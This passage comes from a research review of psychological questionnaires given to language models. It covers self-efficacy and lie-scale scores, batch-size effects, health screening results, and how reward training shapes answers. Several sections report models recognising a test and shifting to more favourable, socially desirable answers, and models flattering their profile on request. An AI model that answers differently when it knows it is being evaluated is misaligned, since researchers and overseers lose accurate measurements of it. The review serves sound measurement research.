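| Optimism | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 14.7 |
| Extraversion, Big Five | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Agreeableness, Big Five | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Neuroticism, Big Five | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Neuroticism, Eysenck | 21.8 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 10.5 (men), 12.5 (women) |
| Lie scale | 9.6 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 7.1 (men), 6.9 (women) |

GPT-3.5's self-efficacy score fell by almost nine points, to exactly the human average. Its training was the same in both conditions, so its high default score depended on the role it played. As an assistant, it rated its ability to cope almost as highly as it did when playing a hero.

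Asking GPT-3.5 to answer as an ordinary person barely changed its optimism score and did not change its Big Five neuroticism score. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 overestimated how cheerful ordinary people are. Newer models differ in how much such a prompt changes their answers. In the test of 41 assistants by Plisiecki and colleagues, those least willing to claim distress as themselves agreed with statements of distress far more often when answering as a typical human. Average agreement among the most willing quarter rose only from .54 to .58.

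Model scores varied less than human scores even where the averages matched. The self-efficacy totals for the ordinary person had a standard deviation of 0.7 over ten runs, compared with 5.3 among people. This difference matters for anyone who wants to use models as simulated samples.

### What the lie scale detects

All five models scored higher than people on the lie scale, which asks about common lapses and unlikely virtues. GPT-4 scored 18.0, about two and a half standard deviations above the average for men.

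The lie scale measures how virtuous respondents claim to be, not lying in general. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to play a liar, its lie score fell from 9.6 to 2.5, well below the human average, because it reported more lapses.

GPT-3.5's lie score rose to 13.2 when it answered as an ordinary person, who would have had plenty of chances to commit the lapses. A program's lack of opportunity to commit them therefore can't fully explain the score. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that models treat the lapses as bad behaviour and avoid admitting to them, even when they are common among people.

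Bodroža and colleagues found a weaker effect in GPT-4 with a different measure. Their questionnaire has one scale for exaggerated competence and another for exaggerated warmth and dutifulness. When told to pretend to be human, GPT-4 scored 0.40 and 0.28 standard deviations above people on these scales, while Meta's Llama 3 scored 1.38 and 1.65 above. GPT-4's results may differ between the two studies because of the questions or the instruction to pretend, so its lie score alone is not a reliable measure of how much it exaggerates its good qualities.

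### Self-confidence in newer models

Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave the General Self-Efficacy scale to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In one condition the models only filled in the scale. In the other three, they first answered three maths questions, answered three common-sense questions, or summarised three texts. The models rated all ten statements in one reply and gave a short reason for each rating.

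These are the totals, with the distance from people worked out for the no-task condition from a human average of 29.55 and a standard deviation of 5.32:

| Model | No task | Distance from people | After maths | After common sense | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | +0.27 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | −0.10 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | −0.29 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | −0.48 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
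| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | −0.67 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | −1.42 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | −1.98 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | −1.98 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | −2.17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | −3.67 | 30 | 26 | 27 |

With no task, only Grok 4 scored above people, and only slightly. The average over all models and conditions was 23.58, more than a standard deviation below the human average. The high self-confidence that Huang and colleagues found in four of their five models does not appear here.

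How low the models' average looks depends on the human norm used for comparison. National averages for the scale range from 20.22 in Japan to 33.19 in Costa Rica, and the models' average is above Japan's. GPT-4 scored 39.9 in 2023, well above even the Costa Rican average.

Acquiescence cannot explain the newer scores, because the models rated some statements much higher than others. Each statement's total across the ten models could range from 10 to 40. "When I am confronted with a problem, I can usually find several solutions" received 34 to 37, depending on the condition. The statement about getting what one wants from an opponent received only 11 or 12, so nearly every model gave it the lowest rating.

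The models' reasons help explain the low totals. Qwen3-30B gave every statement the lowest rating when it had no task, and wrote that the idea of effort did not apply to it. GPT-5 treated effort as its capacity to process and solve a problem, and scored 27. Jackson and colleagues therefore see low scores as partly a mismatch between the scale and the respondent. The statements presuppose effort, coping and intention, and a model trained to deny human qualities will reject them however capable it is. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated itself 18 each time. Six easy questions can't rank the models by ability, but they show that a model can have a low total and still complete the task correctly.

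Qwen3-30B's total rose from 10 to 30 after three maths questions, a change of almost four human standard deviations. Scores within a condition were very stable, however. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the scale three times, 95% of the item ratings were identical, and changing the order of the statements altered only one of 40 totals.

It is unclear how much of the drop since 2023 comes from the models themselves. No model appears in both studies, and Huang and colleagues accepted only numbers, while Jackson and colleagues also asked for reasons. Asking for reasons may make a model's rating depend more on whether the statement applies to it at all. Huang and colleagues saw little change when they asked GPT-3.5 to explain its Big Five answers, but the effect on self-efficacy scores could be different. Giving the same models the scale in both formats would separate the effect of the format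 from differences between models.

### Optimism in eight languages

In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used the LOT-R, as part of a much larger test set of 21 scales and 777 questions in eight languages. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

Without an extra prompt, only 70% of answers to the original questions were valid on average, and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the rest were refusals or replies that avoided choosing. Xie and colleagues raised the average to 90% by telling the models that they were taking a psychological test and should answer with their authentic emotions and thoughts. Scores that rose under this prompt did so by an average of 3.3% of the maximum score, and those that fell did so by an average of 2.1%. These averages cover only questions with valid answers under both prompts, so they leave out questions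 that models answered only because of the new prompt.

Optimism scores were lower in some languages than in English, by 6.4% of the maximum in Japanese and 5.8% in German. On a 24-point total, the Japanese difference would be about 1.5 points, the same amount by which GPT-4 outscored people in PsychoBench. The differences could come from the training text in each language or from the translated wording, since Xie and colleagues used machine translation and checked only a sample by hand.

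Xie and colleagues compared languages and prompts but did not report human scores, so their results cannot show whether these six models are more or less optimistic than people. Jackson and colleagues did not measure optimism. The drop in self-confidence is not a reliable indicator of optimism either, because GPT-4's scores on the two scales were already far apart in 2023.

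## How answers change when a model recognises a psychological test

Huang and colleagues showed their models a whole scale at once, while Li and colleagues put a single statement in each prompt. This difference can greatly affect scores. When Salecha and colleagues varied the number of personality questions per prompt, GPT-4's scores moved by more than one human standard deviation, always in the favourable direction. Their explanation is that after a few questions a model can recognise that it is taking a personality test, and it then gives answers that look better.

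### One question or twenty

Salecha and colleagues used a Big Five questionnaire with 100 items, each rated from 1 to 5. They split it into batches of 1 to 20 questions and opened a new session for every batch, so the model had no access to questions or answers from earlier batches. The instructions resembled those given to people, with an added request to reply with exactly as many numbers as questions. The researchers ran 30 trials.

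The table shows results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The last column gives the American averages that Li and colleagues used. These averages come from a different Big Five questionnaire, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations | American average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 | 3.67 |
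| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 | 3.59 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 | 3.39 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 | 3.78 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 | 2.90 |

The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations, which is enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

The other models moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-4's figure is lower than 1.20 here because this comparison uses batches of 1 and 10.

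| Model | Average change in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Newer models shifted more than older models from the same developer, and Claude 3 Opus shifted more than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Eight models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of newer training methods.

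### Evidence that the models recognise the test

Salecha and colleagues tested whether models could identify a personality survey from five randomly chosen questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

When GPT-4 was told outright that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers moved in the favourable direction even if the prompt contained only one question. The shift was about as large as when it saw five questions at once. This is the best evidence that recognising the test changes the answers, because the prompt stayed short and contained no other questions that could have influenced the answer.

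Recognition probably doesn't explain the whole shift. GPT-4 could already identify the survey from five questions, yet the shift in its scores grew from 1.06 standard deviations in batches of 10 to 1.20 in batches of 20. The model may also be keeping its answers consistent. It writes the ratings in a batch one after another and can see the earlier ones as it goes, so favourable early ratings could make the later ones more favourable.

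A model's ability to name the test only loosely predicts how far its scores move. GPT-3.5 identified the survey less than half as often as Claude 3 did, but its scores shifted by 0.48, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku.

Newer models are very good at identifying what these questionnaires measure. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trait each statement measures in four questionnaires about personality, dark traits, values and moral attitudes. The average score was 0.94 out of 1, whereas guessing on the Big Five Inventory would give about 0.2.

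The researchers then asked the models for answers that would produce the lowest, middle or highest score on each item. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.47. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

Han and colleagues treat these results as signs of contamination, meaning the models saw the questionnaires in their training data. Some of their tests support this better than others. Matching items to traits is weak evidence, because a model needs only ordinary language skills to link a statement about worrying to neuroticism. When they asked models for an item's wording, giving only the questionnaire's name and the item number, the average similarity to the real item was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 that a plain definition of the trait would score. GPT-5 recalled more, scoring 0.56.

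A model can tell which answers look good whether it has memorised a questionnaire or simply understands it, so the distinction matters little for test recognition. But the experiment measured what models can do when told to aim for a score, so it cannot show that they do this without being told.

### What the controls rule out

Salecha and colleagues repeated the batch experiment with several changes, each aimed at a different explanation of the shift.

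The shift did not depend on a particular question order, even though an early question can affect the answers to later ones. It was about the same with the original order, a random order within each trait and a completely random order.

The models might also have memorised answers to the exact wording of the items. Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questions by hand and found similar levels of bias. The bias therefore does not depend on the original wording, but the models could still have recognised the test, because a reworded question about worrying is still obviously a personality question.

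The shift also appeared throughout the tested temperature range, from 0 to 1.2, so it did not depend on one particular setting for randomness.

The remaining suspect was acquiescence. Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire in which every item was reverse-keyed, using negations, and another in which none was:

| Version | GPT-4's average change in points | In human standard deviations |
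|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| No reverse-keyed items | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Only reverse-keyed items | 0.38 | 0.54 |

As the batches grew, GPT-4's overall shift was still favourable in the version with only reverse-keyed items, at about half its usual size. If the model had simply been agreeing more, its scores on the four desirable traits would have fallen in that version. Removing the reverse-keyed items left the average shift roughly unchanged, whereas agreeing more would have produced a larger rise in those four traits.

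It is less clear why reversing the items halved the effect. Acquiescence could be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that negated sentences are harder to answer consistently, which would weaken any pattern in the scores. Salecha and colleagues note that reverse-keyed items also tend to behave differently from ordinary ones in research on people.

### What the batch experiment leaves open

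When GPT-4 answered one question at a time, it scored close to the middle of the scale on most traits. Its scores were slightly less favourable than the American averages in the table on four traits and almost identical on neuroticism. When it answered twenty questions at a time, its scores were more favourable than those averages on all five traits. A researcher could therefore report a positive shift relative to human norms, or none, from the same model and questions.

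Neither set of scores is better evidence of GPT-4's real personality than the other. An average near 3 could come from a model that picks the neutral option because a single statement gives it little information, or from favourable and unfavourable answers that cancel out.

This makes the results in the earlier sections harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues gave models whole scales, and GPT-4 scored 4.8 for agreeableness, compared with 3.64 here for single questions. Their models' high lie-scale scores also came from the whole-scale format. Li and colleagues used single statements, which should have made recognition harder, but their prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mentioned a test, unlike those for the earlier models. If the word "test" had an effect like naming the Big Five survey, it could explain part of the rise in life satisfaction and flourishing from InstructGPT to GPT-4.

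Salecha and colleagues did not test well-being scales. They expect the bias to extend to questionnaires as widely known as the Big Five, but say it may not appear with less familiar or less value-laden ones. "I am satisfied with my life" is about as easy to recognise as a personality item, so the bias could plausibly extend to the life satisfaction scale.

The experiment also cannot show that tuning causes the shift, because all eight models were tuned. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggested that the models had seen this behaviour in their training text and that training on human feedback had then reinforced it. Aadesh Salecha said in the same interview that the effect was hard to trace to a particular phase of training. Testing a base model on the same batches of questions would help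 to show where the shift comes from. If its scores also became more favourable with more questions, the pattern would have to come at least partly from text written by people, who are known to answer this way themselves.

Newer models still score more favourably than people on most traits. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an average conscientiousness of 4.69 for GPT-5, compared with 3.55 for people, and an average neuroticism of 2.11, compared with 3.04. Extraversion was about the same, at 3.10 for GPT-5 and 3.18 for people. A comparison with human norms cannot show how much of these gaps would remain if GPT-5 were given one question at a time.

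### Health questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, used a similar design with four health questionnaires: the GAD-7 for anxiety, the PHQ-9 for depression, the AUDIT for harmful drinking, and the FANTASTIC lifestyle assessment. On the AUDIT, a total of 8 is the usual threshold for hazardous drinking. The FANTASTIC has a maximum score of 100, and higher scores mean healthier habits.

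The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. Newer models have since replaced all four. The last two are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. O'Malley told each model to imagine being a random member of the public. He presented each question in a separate session in one condition and the whole questionnaire in the other, which made the test easy to recognise. O'Malley collected 100 complete sets of answers for each model, questionnaire and condition, and replaced refusals with new attempts.

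Each cell gives the average total with questions shown alone, followed by the total with questions shown together:

| Respondent | Anxiety (GAD-7) | Depression (PHQ-9) | Drinking (AUDIT) | Lifestyle (FANTASTIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8, then 7.7 | 17.5, then 5.6 | 2.5, then 5.2 | 61.6, then 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0, then 7.6 | 13.5, then 7.3 | 3.0, then 2.7 | 64.4, then 72.6 |
| o1-mini | 14.1, then 8.5 | 14.6, then 8.7 | 13.1, then 10.3 | 60.9, then 72.8 |
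| o1 | 13.3, then 10.1 | 13.5, then 11.2 | 11.7, then 7.2 | 59.6, then 70.8 |
| People | 2.7 (men), 3.2 (women) | 2.7 (men), 3.1 (women) | 3.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers became clearly healthier when the model saw all the questions together. The largest change was in GPT-4o mini's depression score, which fell by 11.9 points, or 3.4 human standard deviations. The two exceptions were both on the drinking questionnaire, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, the opposite of what social desirability bias would produce.

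The size of the shift depended on both the model and the questionnaire. On anxiety and depression, scores shifted more for the smaller model in each pair (GPT-4o mini more than GPT-4o, and o1-mini more than o1). On drinking, scores shifted most in the favourable direction for the two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, probably in part because they had more room to improve. With questions shown alone, both scored well above the threshold for hazardous drinking, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were already near the bottom of the scale.

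GPT-4o and o1 began with almost the same anxiety and depression scores, but GPT-4o's fell much further, so starting points do not explain the mental health results. O'Malley does not offer a cause, because OpenAI has not published the training data or reward models. Because models differ in this way, no single correction would work for all models and questionnaires, which matters for anyone who wants to use models as simulated patients.

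It is also debatable whether these shifts are social desirability bias. Even when shown the whole questionnaire, every model reported more anxiety and depression than people do on average, and each of the 14 favourable shifts brought the score closer to the human average. A model trying to describe a typical member of the public more accurately would have produced the same 14 changes.

Seeing all the questions may help with this because a model needs to see them together to notice what its ratings add up to. A model asked about one symptom at a time might give each a moderately high rating, which is believable for a single symptom. If it does this for all nine symptoms of depression, its total score would be that of someone who is quite ill.

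O'Malley considers other explanations. The longer prompt might have made the models write more clinically, or they might have picked middling answers when a question stood alone. The second explanation fits the anxiety and depression scores reasonably well, since single questions averaged at or somewhat above the middle of the scale. It does not fit the drinking scores, which started near the bottom for two models and much higher for the other two. O'Malley still regards recognition as the simplest explanation, mainly because Salecha and colleagues got a shift just by naming the test. But in that study GPT-4 answered a personality questionnaire without playing a member of the public.

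To separate accuracy from social desirability bias, a researcher could tell the model to answer as a person with severe depression. Accurate answers would produce a high score whether the model saw one question or all nine, but social desirability bias would lower the score once the model could recognise the test.

### When recognition does not produce a favourable answer

In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025, later extended with more experiments), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues gave questionnaires to newer chat models playing therapy clients. ChatGPT, running a GPT-5-class model in extended thinking mode, scored 12 out of 21 on the GAD-7 when it received one question per turn and 0 when it received the whole questionnaire at once. This fits the idea that models report fewer symptoms when they recognise a test. Gemini's scores rose instead, from 15 to 19 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 7 to 16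 for Gemini 3.0 Fast, and Gemini often kept reporting severe symptoms after it had identified the test. Claude repeatedly declined to answer as a client.

In another experiment, Khadangi and colleagues kept the questionnaire the same and varied the interviewer's style. They ran 25 sessions in each of four styles, asked the GAD-7 questions one by one at the end, and then checked whether the model could name the test. The model could name it in all 100 sessions.

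| Interviewer's style | Average GAD-7 total |
|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 |
| Cognitive therapy, restating and reframing each answer | 14.0 |
| Neutral, structured interview | 0.04 |
| Declining to discuss feelings but continuing the assessment | 0.00 |

The average for the last style leaves out one session in which the model declined every question.

All the models could name the test, yet their scores ranged from almost no anxiety to nearly severe anxiety. Their ability to name it was checked only after the questions, so they may not have recognised it while answering. Still, the range of scores suggests that recognition alone does not lead to favourable answers.

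Recognising a test may make a model give the answer that suits its role. An assistant in a formal assessment would be expected to report no symptoms, and a client with a sympathetic therapist to disclose some. Seeing a whole test does not guarantee a flattering result, as the low self-efficacy scores in Jackson and colleagues' study show.

### Making every option look equally good

If models favour whichever answer looks best, one remedy is to offer choices that look equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a Big Five questionnaire this way in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. The respondent indicates which of two statements describes it better, instead of rating statements one at a time.

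The researchers started with a public set of 100 personality statements and removed two about voting. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable the characteristic each statement described would be in an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times, in random order, and the average of the 60 ratings became the statement's desirability score.

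Using models as judges could have introduced its own bias. To check, Okada and colleagues had the same two models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated at .95 with the human ratings. This supports the method, although the check used single words rather than the questionnaire's statements.

An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each of the five traits had to appear 12 times. Within these and a few other limits, the program first made the largest difference in desirability within a pair as small as possible and then reduced the remaining differences. In the final set, the two statements in a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. For example, one pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another is "Cut others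 to pieces", rated 1.00, and "Dislike myself", rated 1.02.

The respondent answers on a seven-point scale that runs from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". Simply counting which traits win would not work as a score. Every pair would give its point to one trait at the expense of another, so the points would always add up to the same total and nobody could score high on everything. Okada and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each answer as a difference:

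comparison = (pull of the right statement − pull of the left statement) ÷ √2

A statement's pull is the respondent's level on the trait multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects that trait. Dividing by √2 keeps the comparison on a scale similar to a single rating. The model uses all 30 answers to estimate the trait levels that best explain the choices. A related model scores ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements.

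Okada and colleagues tested nine models: three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each played 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. The models answered both questionnaires twice for each person, once with an instruction to be as honest as possible and once with an instruction to give a really good impression. The measure of socially desirable responding was the difference between the two:

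shift = estimate under "good impression" − estimate under "honest"

effect size = average shift ÷ standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 people

The sign for neuroticism is reversed, so a positive effect always means a more desirable profile. This effect size cannot be compared with the 1.20 that Salecha and colleagues found for GPT-4, because it is calculated by dividing by how much the shifts varied between invented people, not by how much real people differ.

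With ordinary ratings, every model's score on every trait became more desirable when it was instructed to make a good impression, and most models' average effects were above 0.5. With the matched pairs, the average effect fell for every model, typically to 0.5 or less, and many effects on single traits were close to zero. The effect fell most for the models that had shown the largest effects under ordinary ratings. Some models' scores still shifted noticeably, so matching did not remove the bias completely.

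The pairs also made the scores somewhat less accurate. Okada and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the trait levels they had assigned and the levels estimated from the honest answers. This correlation was often lower with the pairs than with ordinary ratings, but for most models it stayed at .50 or above, which the researchers treat as acceptable. Part of the loss may come from having less data, since the paired version collected only 30 comparisons and the ordinary version collected 60 ratings. A longer paired questionnaire might recover some of it.

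This experiment tests whether models can make themselves look better on request, not whether they do so after recognising a test. Both instructions began by telling the model it was about to complete a personality questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues found that this kind of information was enough to shift GPT-4's answers. The "honest" answers may therefore already have been slanted favourably, and subtracting them from the other answers would hide that slant. The accuracy measure would not detect it either, because a correlation does not change if every score rises by the same amount.

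Repeating the batch experiment with matched pairs could show whether they also prevent the spontaneous shift. Applying the method to life satisfaction would take more work, because all five statements on that scale measure the same thing. Each would need to be paired with an equally good-sounding statement from another scale.

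## How instruction tuning and reward training could raise the scores

Instruction tuning may make scores more favourable if the example answers teach a model to sound like a cheerful, capable assistant. Reward training may favour positive or agreeable wording, and safety training may discourage hostile or despairing text. However, training a model to deny having feelings would make some scores less favourable.

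Testing any of these causes requires changing a model's training and then measuring its answers, which many papers that name a cause don't do. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT judge the personality of 155 Czech people from letters they had written. Of the 200 letters by people who rated themselves high in neuroticism, ChatGPT recognised between 11 and 62 as such, depending on the prompt, while two human readers recognised 120 and 81. Derner and colleagues link this slant to training on human feedback, but they did not test a version of the model without it. Their result does show that the slant also affects a model's judgements of other people.

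Li and colleagues also attribute the tuned GPT models' higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism to instruction tuning and reward training, asserting that tuning makes a model more compliant. They add that they knew too little about OpenAI's training data to analyse the reason properly.

### Example answers in an assistant's voice

If nearly all the example answers used in instruction tuning come from a helpful, competent speaker, the model may also answer as that speaker when a questionnaire says "I", even if none of the examples mention well-being. Li and colleagues say that Llama 2's tuning included 27,540 example answers but no psychology-related tasks, so any effect on its questionnaire scores must have come from other kinds of request.

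If this explanation is right, scores should rise most on statements that suit an assistant's work and fall when the prompt gives the model a different role. The PsychoBench scores for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5 prompted to act as an ordinary person fit both predictions. But they don't test the cause, because they compare scales and prompts rather than training. Reward training could also have taught the models the same voice.

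### How reward training changes the probability of an answer

The preference model used in reward training, usually called a reward model, gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater will choose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write out the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

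Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this sum over all pairs:

loss = sum of −log(probability of the recorded choice)

Only the differences between scores matter, so the reward model learns which of two answers is better but not whether either is good.

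The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. With no limit on this, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point to increase the reward.

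This objective has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose a model answers "I am satisfied with my life" with "agree" 30% of the time and "disagree" 70% of the time. The reward model scores "agree" 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The calculation is:

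- starting odds of "agree" = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
- multiplier = exp(1 ÷ 0.5) = 7.4
- new odds = 0.43 × 7.4 = 3.17
- new probability of "agree" = 3.17 ÷ 4.17 = 0.76

The penalty stops the probability of "agree" from rising above 0.76. If "agree" earns a reward of 1 and "disagree" earns 0, the objective is 0.30 for an unchanged model, 0.54 at the solution and 0.40 for a model that always agrees. Always agreeing earns more reward, but the larger penalty outweighs the gain.

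Even a weak preference can have a large effect if β is small. If raters choose the more positive answer only 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.20. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the more positive answer by 7.4. This assumes that the reward model learns the preference accurately and applies it to questionnaire answers, which the raters may never have seen.

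Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs and is designed to reach the same solution.

### Why the answers also become more alike

Multiplying by exp(reward ÷ β) concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward. The next table shows the effect on an invented model that starts with a balanced spread of ratings from 1 to 5, where each step up the scale adds 0.5 to the reward.

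| Rating | Starting model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 22.6% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 30.7% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 41.8% | 74.1% |
| Average | 3.00 | 4.09 | 4.68 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The same reward raises the average and, once it is strong enough, shrinks the spread. A reward for neutral answers would also shrink the spread, but without raising the average, so a narrow spread alone is not a sign of positivity. A weak reward can widen the spread. In the two-option example, the probability of "agree" rises from 0.30 to 0.76, and answers are most mixed when it passes 0.50.

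Published scores fit this pattern only loosely. In Li and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of the flourishing total was 8.4 for GPT-3, 8.6 for InstructGPT, 4.6 for GPT-3.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied less than GPT-3, but InstructGPT did not, and the models differ in more than their reward training. ChatGPT's ratings of the Czech letter writers also varied little on some traits. For extraversion, the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with 1.05 and 0.79 for the two people who read the same letters.

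### What raters and reward models favour

Nothing in the formulas favours cheerful answers. They raise scores only if raters, or the reward models trained on their choices, prefer such answers.

Human ratings provide little evidence that people generally prefer positive replies. Oprea and Bâra analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the better of two replies. The correlation between a reply's sentiment and being chosen was about 0.017. If half the replies are chosen ones, their average sentiment differs from that of the rejected ones by only 0.03 standard deviations. The correlation between polite phrases and being chosen was also close to zero, at about −0.007. Slightly more of the chosen replies had a tone of joy or love, and slightly more of the rejected ones sounded angry.

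These figures may understate the preference. The chosen and rejected texts that Oprea and Bâra print both include the conversation before the reply, which is the same in each pair. If their sentiment scores cover this shared text, it would reduce any measured difference between the replies.

One pair shows why overall sentiment is a poor guide. A user writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The raters rejected a cheerful reply that begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and chose a supportive one that suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. A questionnaire statement about life satisfaction presents no such problem, so it is hard to predict from this dataset which answer the raters would choose.

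Researchers can examine reward models more directly, because these models can score any text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of one, and there were about 128,000 possible answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

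Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as expected from the question. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. The reward models were therefore scoring how well a word fitted the question, rather than scoring positive words higher regardless of the question.

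Christian and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect ratings may still bias reward models towards the positive. Raters usually say which answer is better, not which is worse, and this may make the models more sensitive to differences between good answers than between bad ones. The researchers did not test this by training reward models on both kinds of rating.

Some evidence suggests that reward training may not raise the scores. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models and four language models acting as judges. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that expressed opposite positions on questions from the World Values Survey. When given no information about the user, the six models tended to choose answers that expressed low life satisfaction. They also generally preferred a cold, formal style to a warm one.

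This is evidence against a universal preference for contentment, but the test was narrow. The benchmark has 24 conversations, one for each survey statement, so the life satisfaction result depends on a single conversation rewritten in different styles. The less satisfied answer might have won because it was more balanced or more informative.

Favouring answers that agree with the user is different from favouring positive answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgements and found that the reward models and the people favoured agreement to a similar degree. Language models acting as judges favoured it more than people did. If training on such preferences taught a model to treat questionnaire statements as the user's opinions, the model would agree with gloomy statements as well as hopeful ones, which would produce acquiescence rather than a positive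 slant.

Reward models also differ in what they score highly, partly because developers build them from different language models. Christian and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any preference training.

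The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model can therefore pass on a leaning that came from ordinary text, and comparing a tuned model with its base version would not show that the leaning came from that text.

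Reward models can push survey answers in a consistent direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that they regularly score the opinions of some social groups above those of others. That study covered social, economic and political opinions, and none of these studies scored a model's own answers to a well-being scale. A researcher could give reward models every possible answer to each statement on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, with and without an explanation, and check which answers score highest.

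### Safety training against hostile or despairing text

Safety training can raise scores even if it never rewards cheerful answers. If hostile or despairing answers earn low rewards, they become less likely and the remaining answers become more likely. If this is why scores rise, the model should reject openly hostile statements, while its answers to mild or flattering ones should change little.

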